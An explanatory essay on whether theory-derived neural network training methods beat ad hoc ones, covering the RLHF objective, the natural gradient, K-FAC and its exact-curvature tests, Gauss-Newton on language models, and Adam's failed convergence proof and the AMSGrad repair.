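# Do mathematically principled training methods outperform ad hoc ones over time?

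## What makes a training method principled, and how could one tell whether it does better?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training method is a procedure for adjusting them. Researchers sometimes derive such a procedure from a theorem or a stated goal. More often they try things, keep what works and look for the reason later. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they concede that it plays little part in day-to-day practice and that training large models is still "more alchemy than science".

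Whether derived methods hold up better over time matters to anyone who has to choose a method early, including alignment researchers. The derivation is available when a method appears, but evidence from large models and other laboratories takes years to accumulate, so early adopters have to decide how much weight to give the derivation.

### Losses, policies and distances

Training needs a loss: a single number for how badly the network fits the data, usually an average over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. In symbols, gradient descent repeats

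w_{k+1} = w_k − α∇f(w_k),

where w stands for the parameters, f for the loss and α for the learning rate, or step size. Going through all the data for every step costs too much, so practitioners use the gradient of a small random batch, which is noisy (stochastic gradient descent). An optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into updates. Adam, the usual choice, gives every parameter its own step size, which it works out from running averages of recent gradients. Other optimizers multiply the whole gradient by a matrix, a preconditioner, that can rotate the update as well as rescale it.

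Reinforcement learning covers tasks that come with scores instead of correct answers. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the subject, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to pick actions, usually a probability distribution over them. A reward is a number the environment returns at each step, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the policy is the model's distribution over next tokens.

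Language models go through both sorts of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, simply by minimizing a loss. Post-training then makes the model usable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, the model imitates human demonstrations. People then compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer in each such preference pair the higher score. Finally, the language model trains by reinforcement learning to raise that score, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model.

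Total variation and KL divergence are two common measures of how far a new policy has moved away from an old one. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. KL divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the other's. Suppose an old policy gives two possible tokens 50% each and a new one gives them 80% and 20%. The total variation is 0.3. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Swapping the policies changes it to about 0.22, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 0.31 here. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation. A small total variation doesn't guarantee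 a small KL divergence, which can be huge when the new policy gives some probability to a token that the old one gave almost none.

### From theorem to code

A method is principled if its designers derived the update rule from a stated objective, theorem or invariance before they tested it. It is ad hoc if they adopted it because it did well in trials, and justified it afterwards or not at all. A typical method falls between the two, with a derived core and a number of adjustments needed to make it train. The order matters because most successful methods have acquired some derivation by now, so having one does little to show that a method began as principled.

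A derivation also has a long way to go before it becomes a program. The last stage of RLHF is a good place to watch this happen. It maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the price of moving away from it. Over all conceivable policies, this problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

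The best policy, derived without approximation, is the reference model with its probabilities shifted toward high-reward answers. If the reference model gives two answers a 50% probability each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better answer's probability rises to 73% when β is 1 and 88% when β is 0.5.

The first approximation is the reward r. The theorem holds for any reward, but the one used here is a learned proxy for human judgment. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes it only as a "hope" that increasing the proxy reward will also increase the true reward. Computing the exact solution is also infeasible, because it would require enumerating every possible answer. Practitioners sample answers and improve the policy gradually, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. They often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has its own theory and approximations.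 The penalty is approximate too, because programs estimate it from the log-ratios of the sampled tokens.

The code can also depart from the theorem. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They attributed most of PPO's gain over TRPO, its more principled predecessor, to such additions. Each departure from the theorem may be harmless, but the proof covers only the method before these changes, and it takes experiments to find out whether the conclusion still holds after them.

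### Five kinds of grounding

When someone says that a method has theory behind it, this can mean at least five things, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

It may mean a guarantee, a proved statement about the method's behaviour under stated assumptions. Mark Schmidt, an optimization researcher, works through the textbook case in a tutorial for the machine learning conference ICML, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026). Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient can change from place to place. Then each step of gradient descent satisfies

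f(w_{k+1}) ≤ f(w_k) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w_k)‖²,

so any learning rate below 2/L lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. Take f(w) = 50w², for which L is 100 and each step multiplies w by 1 − 100α. A rate of 0.019 gives a factor of −0.9, and w closes in on the minimum. A rate of 0.021 gives −1.1, and w flies off. The theorem is correct and, for neural networks, nearly empty, since they have no finite L. Even the local curvature won't sit still. When each step uses all the data, it can climb until the chosen learning rate sits right at the limit, so the quantity that the theorem treats as fixed depends on the very setting it ought to determine.

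A method has an invariance if it behaves the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the parameterization or the network's width. Multiplying the loss by ten makes gradient descent's steps ten times as long, but it doesn't change the steps of sign descent, which uses only whether each slope is positive or negative. Rotating the coordinates changes sign descent's path but not gradient descent's. Both invariances hold without any assumption about curvature, which is a large part of their appeal, but the algebra doesn't determine which changes are irrelevant. Adam behaves much like sign descent with momentum, and Schmidt notes that real data can produce structure that suits its dependence on the coordinates. Width seems safer to treat as irrelevant. Simon and colleagues count the transfer of settings from small models to large ones among the places where theory already helps practitioners.

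The tilted policy of RLHF is derived exactly from an objective, so only the objective is open to dispute. If the objective is faulty, the policy will have the same fault.

A more modest use of mathematics is to check a method for a bias or an error. Suppose that sign descent now uses one random example per step, and that three examples have slopes of +3, −1 and −1 for some parameter. The average slope is positive, so the parameter should go down. But two of the three signs are negative, so on average the method pushes it up. Larger batches reduce this bias. Such a check identifies a specific defect that researchers can then measure, but it doesn't prove that a method is good.

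The last kind of theory explains a method that people already know works. Practitioners usually shuffle a dataset and go through all of it before reshuffling, whereas classic theory assumes independent random draws. They have seen faster convergence this way for years. Proofs came late because the shuffled order biases the gradient estimates, and in Schmidt's view theory here "might just eventually verify the obvious". Reviewers rejected the paper on AdamW, a variant of Adam that changes how the parameters shrink toward zero, three times. The final review mentioned the lack of theoretical justification in earlier versions but acknowledged that many other groups had by then confirmed the improvement. Such explanations can be true and useful, but they are very weak evidence that theory helps identify better methods, since people already knew these methods worked.

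### What counts as doing better

One method can beat another on the best score it reaches, on robustness (keeping its advantage, or at least avoiding collapse, across tasks, model sizes, random seeds, settings and implementations), on adoption, or on how much computation it needs. A method often does well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, Newton's method uses the full matrix of second derivatives as its preconditioner and solves a quadratic problem in a single step, the fewest possible. But for a model with a billion parameters, that matrix has 10^18 entries, which makes the step impractical to compute.

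Adoption is a conservative measure of whether a training method does better, because a failed training run is expensive. Schmidt mentions a major language model whose release was delayed because its makers tried a new method. A method may therefore be widely used because it is reliable, or just because developers are cautious about switching.

Verdicts also change over time. In 2015 Schmidt thought that theory and practice were coming together, because stochastic methods with good proofs were also getting leading results. Variance-reduced methods, which cancel much of the noise in stochastic gradients, were faster in both theory and experiments for many classic problems, but they did not help on deep networks and could even slow training. In 2025 a new variant called MARS ranked among the best methods in a comparison at large batch sizes. It is hard to say whether this counts as a win for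 theory, but it suggests that a method can fail for a decade because of the conditions in which people ran it.

Some of the disagreement comes from poor comparisons. Researchers often tune the settings of their own method much more carefully than those of the older one. Better results are therefore weak evidence for a new method unless it beats a tuned baseline, meaning the older method tuned with equal care. Some comparisons also use too few random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a run, such as the starting parameters. Results in reinforcement learning vary so much between seeds that Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each estimate in their main comparison. An advantage on small models may also shrink on large ones.

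A different kind of confound arises if theorists mostly write about methods that have already succeeded, because theory and success will then appear together in the record whatever the cause. By Schmidt's stricter standard, theory should have predicted that deep networks would need normalization (layers that keep the signals inside a network at a steady size) before practitioners discovered it.

### The alchemy dispute

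The argument became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for an older paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), complaining that the field's practical success had outpaced its understanding. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) revisited the talk's examples, including cases in which merely changing the order of addition led gradient descent to a very different solution.

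In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. His stronger argument came from the field's own history. Neural networks have non-convex losses (roughly, landscapes that may have many valleys), so nothing guaranteed that training would converge. Researchers therefore dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, although neural networks already worked well in many situations. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

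If that account is right, it is serious evidence against requiring a guarantee before accepting a method, because that rule would have excluded the field's most successful method. The list of inventions is weaker evidence because it includes only inventions that worked. Schmidt grants that methods without proofs "are changing the world", but he also points to a huge literature of methods that work only in their own papers. Theory has failures too. According to ICML's abstract for his tutorial, theory papers often propose algorithms that nobody adopts. A fair comparison would have to count the failures on both sides, which is much harder than counting the successes.

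In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered, "I don't think the problem is one of theory," and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from. Recht put better experiments ahead of more theory. The news article *Google AI Expert* describes a later proposal by Rahimi and several colleagues to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time and see whether the rest still works. Engstrom and colleagues then did much the same with PPO.

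Recht's addendum also contains a confound. Practitioners adjust their network designs until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so the networks in use suit those optimizers. Any new optimizer starts at a disadvantage on these networks, whether or not a theorem supports it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up far ahead of methods with human knowledge built in. The methods that lost were programs that contained what people understood about the structure of chess or the human vocal tract. An optimizer contains no such knowledge, whether its designers derived it or found it by chance, so the essay doesn't settle this dispute, although people sometimes read it as a verdict. Sutton even lists "certain kinds of invariances" among the few things that modern vision networks keep. The lesson applies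 to principled methods mainly because a derived update that takes too much compute to use on a large model will lose out, however good each step may be.

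## Did the natural gradient deliver what its derivation promised?

In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, Amari (1998) derived the natural gradient from a geometric argument and proved that, in the long run, it uses data as efficiently as any method can. He also suggested that plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls, "might disappear". Computing the exact update is impractical for a large network, so researchers have built approximations that need less computation. A few have run the exact method to test whether it performs as well as the argument implies.

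### Steepest descent, measured by predictions

A small step along −∇f lowers the loss more than any other step of the same length, where length is the square root of the summed squares of the parameter changes. This is an odd way to measure a change to a model, because moving one parameter by 1 can greatly change the predictions while moving another by 1 hardly affects them.

Suppose a model's output is a normal distribution and its only parameter is the mean. Moving the mean by d changes the distribution by a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Moving it by 1 therefore gives a KL divergence of 50 when σ is 0.1 and 0.005 when σ is 10. The old and new distributions barely overlap in the first case and are almost the same in the second, but gradient descent treats both moves as the same length.

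Amari's method measures a step by its effect on the output distribution. For a small step d,

KL ≈ ½ dᵀF d, with F = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, an average over the inputs and over outputs sampled from the model's own distribution p. For the normal distribution above, F is 1/σ². For very small steps, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence doesn't matter.

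Now look for the step that lowers the loss most for a fixed amount of KL. To first order, the loss changes by ∇fᵀd. Minimizing this while holding ½dᵀF d constant gives the condition ∇f + μF d = 0 for some multiplier μ, so d is proportional to −F⁻¹∇f. The update is

w_{k+1} = w_k − αF⁻¹∇f(w_k),

which is gradient descent with the inverse Fisher matrix as preconditioner. In the example it multiplies the gradient by σ², so the narrow distribution gets small steps and the wide one large steps. Reinforcement learning has its own version, the natural policy gradient.

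To illustrate the invariance, suppose one program stores the mean in metres and another stores it in kilometres. The slope per kilometre is a thousand times the slope per metre. With the same learning rate, gradient descent therefore changes the stored number a thousand times as much in the kilometre program, which moves the mean a million times as far. The Fisher matrix is also a million times as large in that program, so dividing the slope by it makes both programs move the mean the same distance. Amari's *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* adds that the Fisher matrix gives the only invariant way to measure distance between such distributions. Anyone who requires invariance must therefore use it, which is much of the derivation's appeal.

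### How much the theorems establish

Martens (2014) showed in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the natural gradient's invariance to reparameterization holds exactly for linear changes of parameters, such as a change of units, or for infinitely small steps. For nonlinear changes with steps of ordinary size, it holds only approximately.

Damping further weakens the natural gradient's invariance to parameterization. In some directions the Fisher matrix F has eigenvalues (strengths of curvature) close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large steps. Programs therefore add a constant λ to the diagonal before inverting. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) notes that this loses the invariance. For example, if σ is 0.1 metres, F is 100 when the program works in metres and 100 million when it works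 in kilometres. A λ of 100 halves the step in metres but barely changes it in kilometres. When damping is large, according to *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018), the method approaches plain gradient descent, which lacks this invariance.

Under certain assumptions, Amari proved that in online learning, where the method sees each example only once, natural gradient steps with a learning rate of 1/t eventually estimate the parameters as accurately as the best method that keeps all the data. This result isn't unique to the natural gradient, since Martens proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches the same asymptotic speed on quadratic losses if one averages its successive parameter values. The natural gradient can recover from a bad starting point much faster than averaged SGD when curvature is very uneven. That advantage may matter more in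 practice, since people usually stop training long before the asymptotic regime, but Amari's theorem doesn't cover it.

Martens has a more basic objection. The geometric argument supplies a direction, and no obvious reason why a step of useful length in that direction should lower the loss more than an ordinary gradient step. A straight line through parameter space can bend away from its target in the space of distributions. He proposes to treat the natural gradient as a second-order method, one that fits a quadratic bowl to the loss and jumps toward the bottom of the bowl. Newton's method does this with the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives. For a neural network the Hessian splits into two parts:

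H = average of JᵀH_L J + terms from the curvature of the network itself.

J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The first part of the Hessian, JᵀH_L J, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the usual losses it never has negative curvature, so the quadratic approximation it gives always has a minimum, whereas the one given by the full Hessian can decrease without bound.

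The Fisher matrix has the same form as the Gauss-Newton matrix, except that the Fisher matrix of the output distribution replaces H_L, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The two matrices are identical for squared error and for the cross-entropy loss used to train language models (if the final conversion of scores into probabilities is counted as part of the loss), so a natural gradient step is then the same as a Gauss-Newton step. This reinterpretation came well after the original derivation and was more useful to engineers, because it suggested natural step sizes and let them draw on decades of experience with damping.

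The equivalence depends on sampling outputs from the model. Many programs instead use the labels in the training data, which takes less computation and gives the empirical Fisher. Martens uses the loss ½w² to show how much this can matter. The true Fisher matrix is 1, so a step with α = 1 lands on the minimum at w = 0. The empirical Fisher is w², so the same step from w = 0.1 lands at −9.9.

### How K-FAC makes it affordable

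Inverting the Fisher matrix of a network with a million parameters takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations by standard methods. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) used a series of approximations, together called K-FAC, to reduce the computation to a few times that of an ordinary gradient.

It first treats each layer separately, keeping only the blocks of the matrix that relate weights within the same layer. (A more elaborate version also keeps some of the interaction between neighbouring layers.) This doesn't reduce the size enough, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block alone is as large as the matrix above.

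The next approximation exploits the form of a layer's gradient. For a single example, the gradient of a weight is the product of two numbers: the activity of the unit it comes from and the derivative of the loss at the unit it feeds. With a for the vector of activities and g for the vector of derivatives, the layer's gradient is gaᵀ and its block of the Fisher matrix is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix. K-FAC swaps the average of the products for the product of the averages:

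E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G.

The approximation would be exact if products of activities were statistically independent of products of derivatives, but they generally aren't. If a² and g² are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the other half, the true average of a²g² is 2 and the approximation gives 1. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact, though it captured the coarse structure of the matrix on a small digit classifier.

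What they get in return is a very cheap inverse. The inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so if V is the gradient of the layer's weights, the update is proportional to

−G⁻¹V A⁻¹.

The program now stores and inverts two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. It can also estimate them with running averages over many batches, which would be impractical for the exact matrix.

Finally, the derivation gave too little guidance on damping. The textbook procedure adds λ to the diagonal of A ⊗ G, but Martens and Grosse found no value of λ that worked well enough. Through trial and error, they arrived at a scheme that adds separate constants to the diagonals of A and G, then uses the exact Fisher matrix to rescale the step. They had first split the damping to save computation, but it often worked better than damping A ⊗ G directly, for reasons they described as "still somewhat mysterious".

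### Exact updates lose to their approximation

If K-FAC works because it approximates the natural gradient, the exact natural gradient should work at least as well. *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* (Benzing, 2022) tests this prediction. The experiments use an algebraic identity to invert a damped Fisher matrix estimated from D examples by inverting a much smaller matrix whose size depends on D. This makes exact updates practical to compute when D is small.

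Benzing trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, in batches of 100, and tuned every optimizer separately. K-FAC's training loss was 10 to 20 times lower than the exact method's. The same happened on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

K-FAC's running averages draw on more data than a single batch, an advantage that doesn't come from its approximations. To control for this, Benzing restricted K-FAC to the current batch in some runs and gave the exact method up to 4,000 images for its Fisher matrix in others, but K-FAC still performed better. In the strictest control, the training set had only 1,000 images and every step used all of them, so the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse were all exact. The natural gradient now beat gradient descent with momentum, as expected from the theory, but K-FAC beat both.

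K-FAC's advantage depended on damping A and G separately. When Benzing replaced this with standard damping, the advantage vanished and K-FAC performed about as well as SGD. Ignoring the interactions between layers wasn't the reason for its lead, because K-FAC also led in a single-layer network, where there are no such interactions, and against a method that used the exact block for each layer. Invariance can't explain the ranking either, since the exact method has more of it.

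The two kinds of damping can give very different results. Suppose λ is 0.01 and A and G are of similar overall size, so that each receives a constant of 0.1. In a direction where A has the eigenvalue 1 and G has 0.001, textbook damping gives 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. Separate damping gives 1.1 × 0.101, or about 0.111, which is ten times as much. Increasing G's eigenvalue tenfold, to 0.01, would raise this only to 0.121. With this much damping, the smaller eigenvalues of G have almost no influence on the step.

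As the damping of G grows, the update gets closer to −V(A + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Benzing calls this method FOOF and describes it as gradient descent on neurons. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight along its own slope, while FOOF adjusts the weights to move each neuron's output along that output's slope. For a neuron with one input a and a derivative g at its output, gradient descent changes the weight by −αga and so changes the output by −αga². With an input of 10, the output moves 100 times as far as −αg, and with an input of 0.1, it moves a hundredth as far. Without damping, FOOF moves the output by −αg in both cases. Its preconditioner depends only on the layer's inputs, not on the loss, so FOOF isn't a second-order method in the usual sense.

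This explanation came after the fact, but it implies that K-FAC should do at least as well without G. Benzing tested this and found that it held in nearly every setting. FOOF often reached a lower loss than K-FAC, including on a larger image network, and each step was about 1.5 times faster. The exception was a set of autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), where K-FAC did slightly better overall.

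The experiments used small image models, and Benzing tuned and compared the methods by training loss, so the results are little evidence of how well the trained networks generalize. But they are strong evidence about why K-FAC works, because each control rules out a rival explanation. The derivation did produce the matrix A, but the reason it gave for using A looks wrong. It also produced a second matrix, whose influence then had to be suppressed by a rule found through trial and error.

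Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, derived a simplified K-FAC without approximating the Fisher matrix. They studied how SGD fails when some inputs vary more than others, using two artificial problems in which a two-layer network must find hidden structure in its inputs. In one problem, the answer depends mainly on a single direction. If half of the inputs have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, their formula gives a correlation of only 0.89 between the true direction and the one SGD learns in its first step, even with plentiful data. Multiplying by the inverse of A brings the correlation to 1 as the damping shrinks.

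In the other problem, the network must learn a small set of features that it can reuse on a related task. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD can become arbitrarily slow when the output layer is badly scaled, and that their version of K-FAC, once close to the solution, converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the scaling. In experiments, K-FAC recovered the features better than SGD, Adam and the exact natural gradient. Some of the other methods also reduced the training loss, but they learned the wrong features and did badly on the related task.

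This confirms Benzing's ranking but only part of the explanation. K-FAC also beat an earlier method that preconditions with the input matrix alone, and in the proof the second matrix, G, removes the dependence on scaling. So G seems to help in some problems and hurt in others. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) concludes from this work that K-FAC has a different and "potentially superior" geometry suited to learning features, but results from two-layer networks and synthetic data are limited evidence for that claim.

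### Full Gauss-Newton on language models

The best evidence for exact curvature comes from language models. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) investigated how much performance approximations sacrifice to save compute. They trained models of 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text, and compared full Gauss-Newton with AdamW and with SOAP and Muon, two newer optimizers that precondition each layer's weight matrix.

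The method avoids constructing the Gauss-Newton matrix, which would be far too large. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters, and the loss with a quadratic approximation. A Gauss-Newton step would land exactly at the minimum of this simplified problem, so the method searches for that minimum with many small Muon updates. A line search then tests five fractions of the resulting step, from the whole step down to a quarter, and keeps the one with the lowest real loss. A layerwise version solves a separate problem for each layer while holding the other layers fixed.

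The main comparison counted the steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25, using batches so large that larger ones would hardly have helped. The token totals below are the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Method | Steps | Tokens per batch | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 | 120 million | 9 billion |
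| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | about 35 billion |

Full Gauss-Newton needed less than a fifth as many steps as SOAP, a very large gap for an optimizer comparison, but the batches were far larger than normal. The standard data budget for a model of 150 million parameters is about 3 billion tokens, so a single batch of 240 million would use 8% of it. When Abreu and colleagues kept to that budget and varied the batch size, SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed about equally well up to 4 million tokens per batch, and Gauss-Newton pulled ahead only with larger batches. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps. AdamW stayed above 4.4 at that batch size, though it had reached 3.4 with small batches.

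A step also differs greatly between the two methods. Each Gauss-Newton step contains a series of Muon updates that use about 131,000 tokens each, so a batch of 240 million tokens requires roughly 1,800 updates, run one after another. Abreu and colleagues treat Muon applied directly to the real loss, with the same small batches, as the best result their method could achieve. Their program also runs about 1.5 times slower than standard training and would not save computation. They present it as a way to measure what better curvature information could achieve.

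Taken that way, the result still shows that a quadratic model of the loss stays accurate over steps long enough that 54 of them suffice. A variant that kept the loss's higher-order terms did hardly any better. Ignoring the interactions between layers also preserves most of the benefit.

### Can both results be right?

Language models use cross-entropy loss, so Gauss-Newton and the natural gradient coincide here, and both groups tested the same matrix but compared it with different methods. Benzing found that K-FAC beats exact curvature, and Abreu and colleagues found that exact curvature beats SOAP and Muon. K-FAC wasn't among their baselines, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it would be surprising if K-FAC needed fewer steps than the 54 that exact curvature took, when SOAP, which also preconditions each layer with a pair of matrices, needed 292.

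Batch size probably accounts for part of the difference. A Fisher matrix estimated from 100 images, with one sampled label each, describes curvature in at most 100 directions, while the network has many thousands of weights. The largest batches in the language experiments contained more tokens than the model had parameters. The near-tie with SOAP at smaller batches fits this explanation, but Benzing's control with 1,000 images does not, because the exact method used the whole training set at every step and still lost.

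How step length is controlled may matter more. Benzing tuned the learning rate and damping carefully for each method but, like much earlier work, kept both fixed during each run. Martens argues that no single damping value suits all of training, and Martens and Grosse compare powerful second-order methods to racing cars, which need better control systems to stay on the road. Fixed settings could therefore handicap an exact method more than its approximation. Abreu and colleagues used a line search and found it essential for stable training with Gauss-Newton.

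Their inner solver, Muon, also makes the result harder to interpret. It takes a limited number of steps toward the minimum of the quadratic approximation and, as they acknowledge, probably doesn't reach it. Stopping early tends to shorten the step most in directions of weak curvature, where an exact step would be longest, so it works rather like damping. Muon also rescales updates in its own way, which may affect the result. Their "full" Gauss-Newton may owe some of its success to being inexact, much as K-FAC does.

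In both studies, interactions between layers mattered fairly little. Their results for curvature within a layer conflict. Using exact curvature for each layer worked clearly worse than K-FAC on small image models in one study, and much better than SOAP on language models in the other. The difference in task and scale might explain this, but neither study varied those enough to tell.

Two experiments would help settle the question. One would add K-FAC and FOOF to the language model comparison, and the other would repeat Benzing's comparison with a line search and adaptive damping for the exact method. Benzing points out that the literature contained no meaningful comparison of K-FAC with Hessian-free optimization, an older method that uses exact curvature and adaptive damping. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of K-FAC's lead comes from a better update and how much from poor control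 of the exact method's step size and damping.

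## Why did Adam stay the default after its convergence proof failed?

In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) combined two earlier optimizers and added a correction of their own, whereas the natural gradient came from a single argument. Their convergence proof for Adam was wrong. Other researchers later found the error and offered a repaired optimizer with a new proof, but most people kept using Adam.

### Where Adam's parts came from

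The older of the two optimizers is AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) introduced in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*. It divides each parameter's gradient by the root of the sum of all that parameter's squared gradients so far:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α g_t / √(g_1² + … + g_t²).

A parameter that rarely receives a gradient has a small sum, so it takes a large step when one arrives. This helps with rare but informative features, such as uncommon words.

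AdaGrad also has a guarantee, stated in terms of regret. Suppose the optimizer faces a new loss f_t at every step. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

R_T = Σ f_t(w_t) − min_w Σ f_t(w).

For convex losses (which have no separate valleys) with bounded gradients, AdaGrad's regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so its average regret, R_T/T, goes to zero.

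AdaGrad's sum never shrinks, however, so its steps keep getting smaller, often too small for deep networks. RMSProp, a heuristic that Tieleman and Hinton presented in a 2012 online course and never published as a paper, replaces the sum with a running average that forgets old gradients. Adam adds a running average of the gradient itself:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

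w_{t+1} = w_t − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

The default settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m averages over roughly the last 10 gradients and v over the last 1,000. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, which gives m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Without this correction, the first step would be about 3.2α instead of α.

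Kingma and Ba derived the bias correction and noted that multiplying the loss by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged. They also noted that v̂, the corrected running average of squared gradients, approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The natural gradient would divide by that diagonal, but Adam divides by its square root, which they described only as more conservative. Adam is thus mostly an ad hoc method with one derived correction and one useful invariance.

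"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" claimed to prove a regret bound of order √T, like AdaGrad's, for convex losses when the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t and β₁ decays toward zero. The paper acknowledged that this analysis did not apply to non-convex problems. Practitioners therefore had little to lose when the proof failed, since even a correct one would not have covered neural networks.

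### How Adam ends up at the worst point

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) traced the error to the proof's assumption that the effective learning rate, α_t/√v_t, never increases. AdaGrad satisfies this assumption because its sum of squared gradients only grows. Adam uses a moving average instead, so v falls again once a large gradient has faded from the average, and the effective learning rate can then rise.

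Reddi and colleagues' counterexample has one parameter, x, restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. The losses are straight lines whose slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The losses in one cycle add up to (C − 2)x, which is lowest at x = −1 and highest at x = 1. They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²). With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and v soon settles into a repeating pattern. The moves below are in multiples of the learning rate.

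| Slope | v | Gradient descent's move | Adam's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 |

The slope of 3 enters v immediately, so Adam divides it by 2.9 and moves only about one unit to the left. The large gradient then fades almost completely from v, so the two slopes of −1 each produce a nearly full-sized step to the right. Together these steps exceed the one to the left, much as in sign descent, so Adam drifts to +1 and stays there, with a regret of 2 in every cycle.

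Nobody trains with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some convex problem. The usual settings all satisfy this condition. To construct such a problem, they made the large slope rarer and steeper as the settings required. In one demonstration with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to +1.

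Adam can fail even without such extreme slopes. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that, for every fixed β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on some problem whose slopes all lie between 1 and 3 in size. They use the three-step cycle again, with a large slope just above 2. How far above 2 it can go depends on the settings, and putting Adam's defaults into their formulas gives a margin of only about 0.00005. At those defaults, Adam still goes to the worst point in this example, but that point is hardly worse than the best, and the average regret is below 0.00004 per step.

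### A repair with a proof

Reddi and colleagues' main repair, AMSGrad, changes one line of Adam. It divides by the root of the largest v so far,

v̂_t = max(v̂_{t−1}, v_t),

so the effective learning rate cannot rise. (The hat here marks a maximum, not the correction for starting at zero.) In the example with C = 3, v̂ stays at 8.21. The large slope still moves x by −1.05, but each small one now moves it by only +0.35. The total is −0.35 per cycle, so x moves left to −1, the best point.

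*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* won a best paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, but its convergence proof for AMSGrad also needed repair. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that the proof treated settings that can change from step to step as if they were equal, and supplied a new proof.

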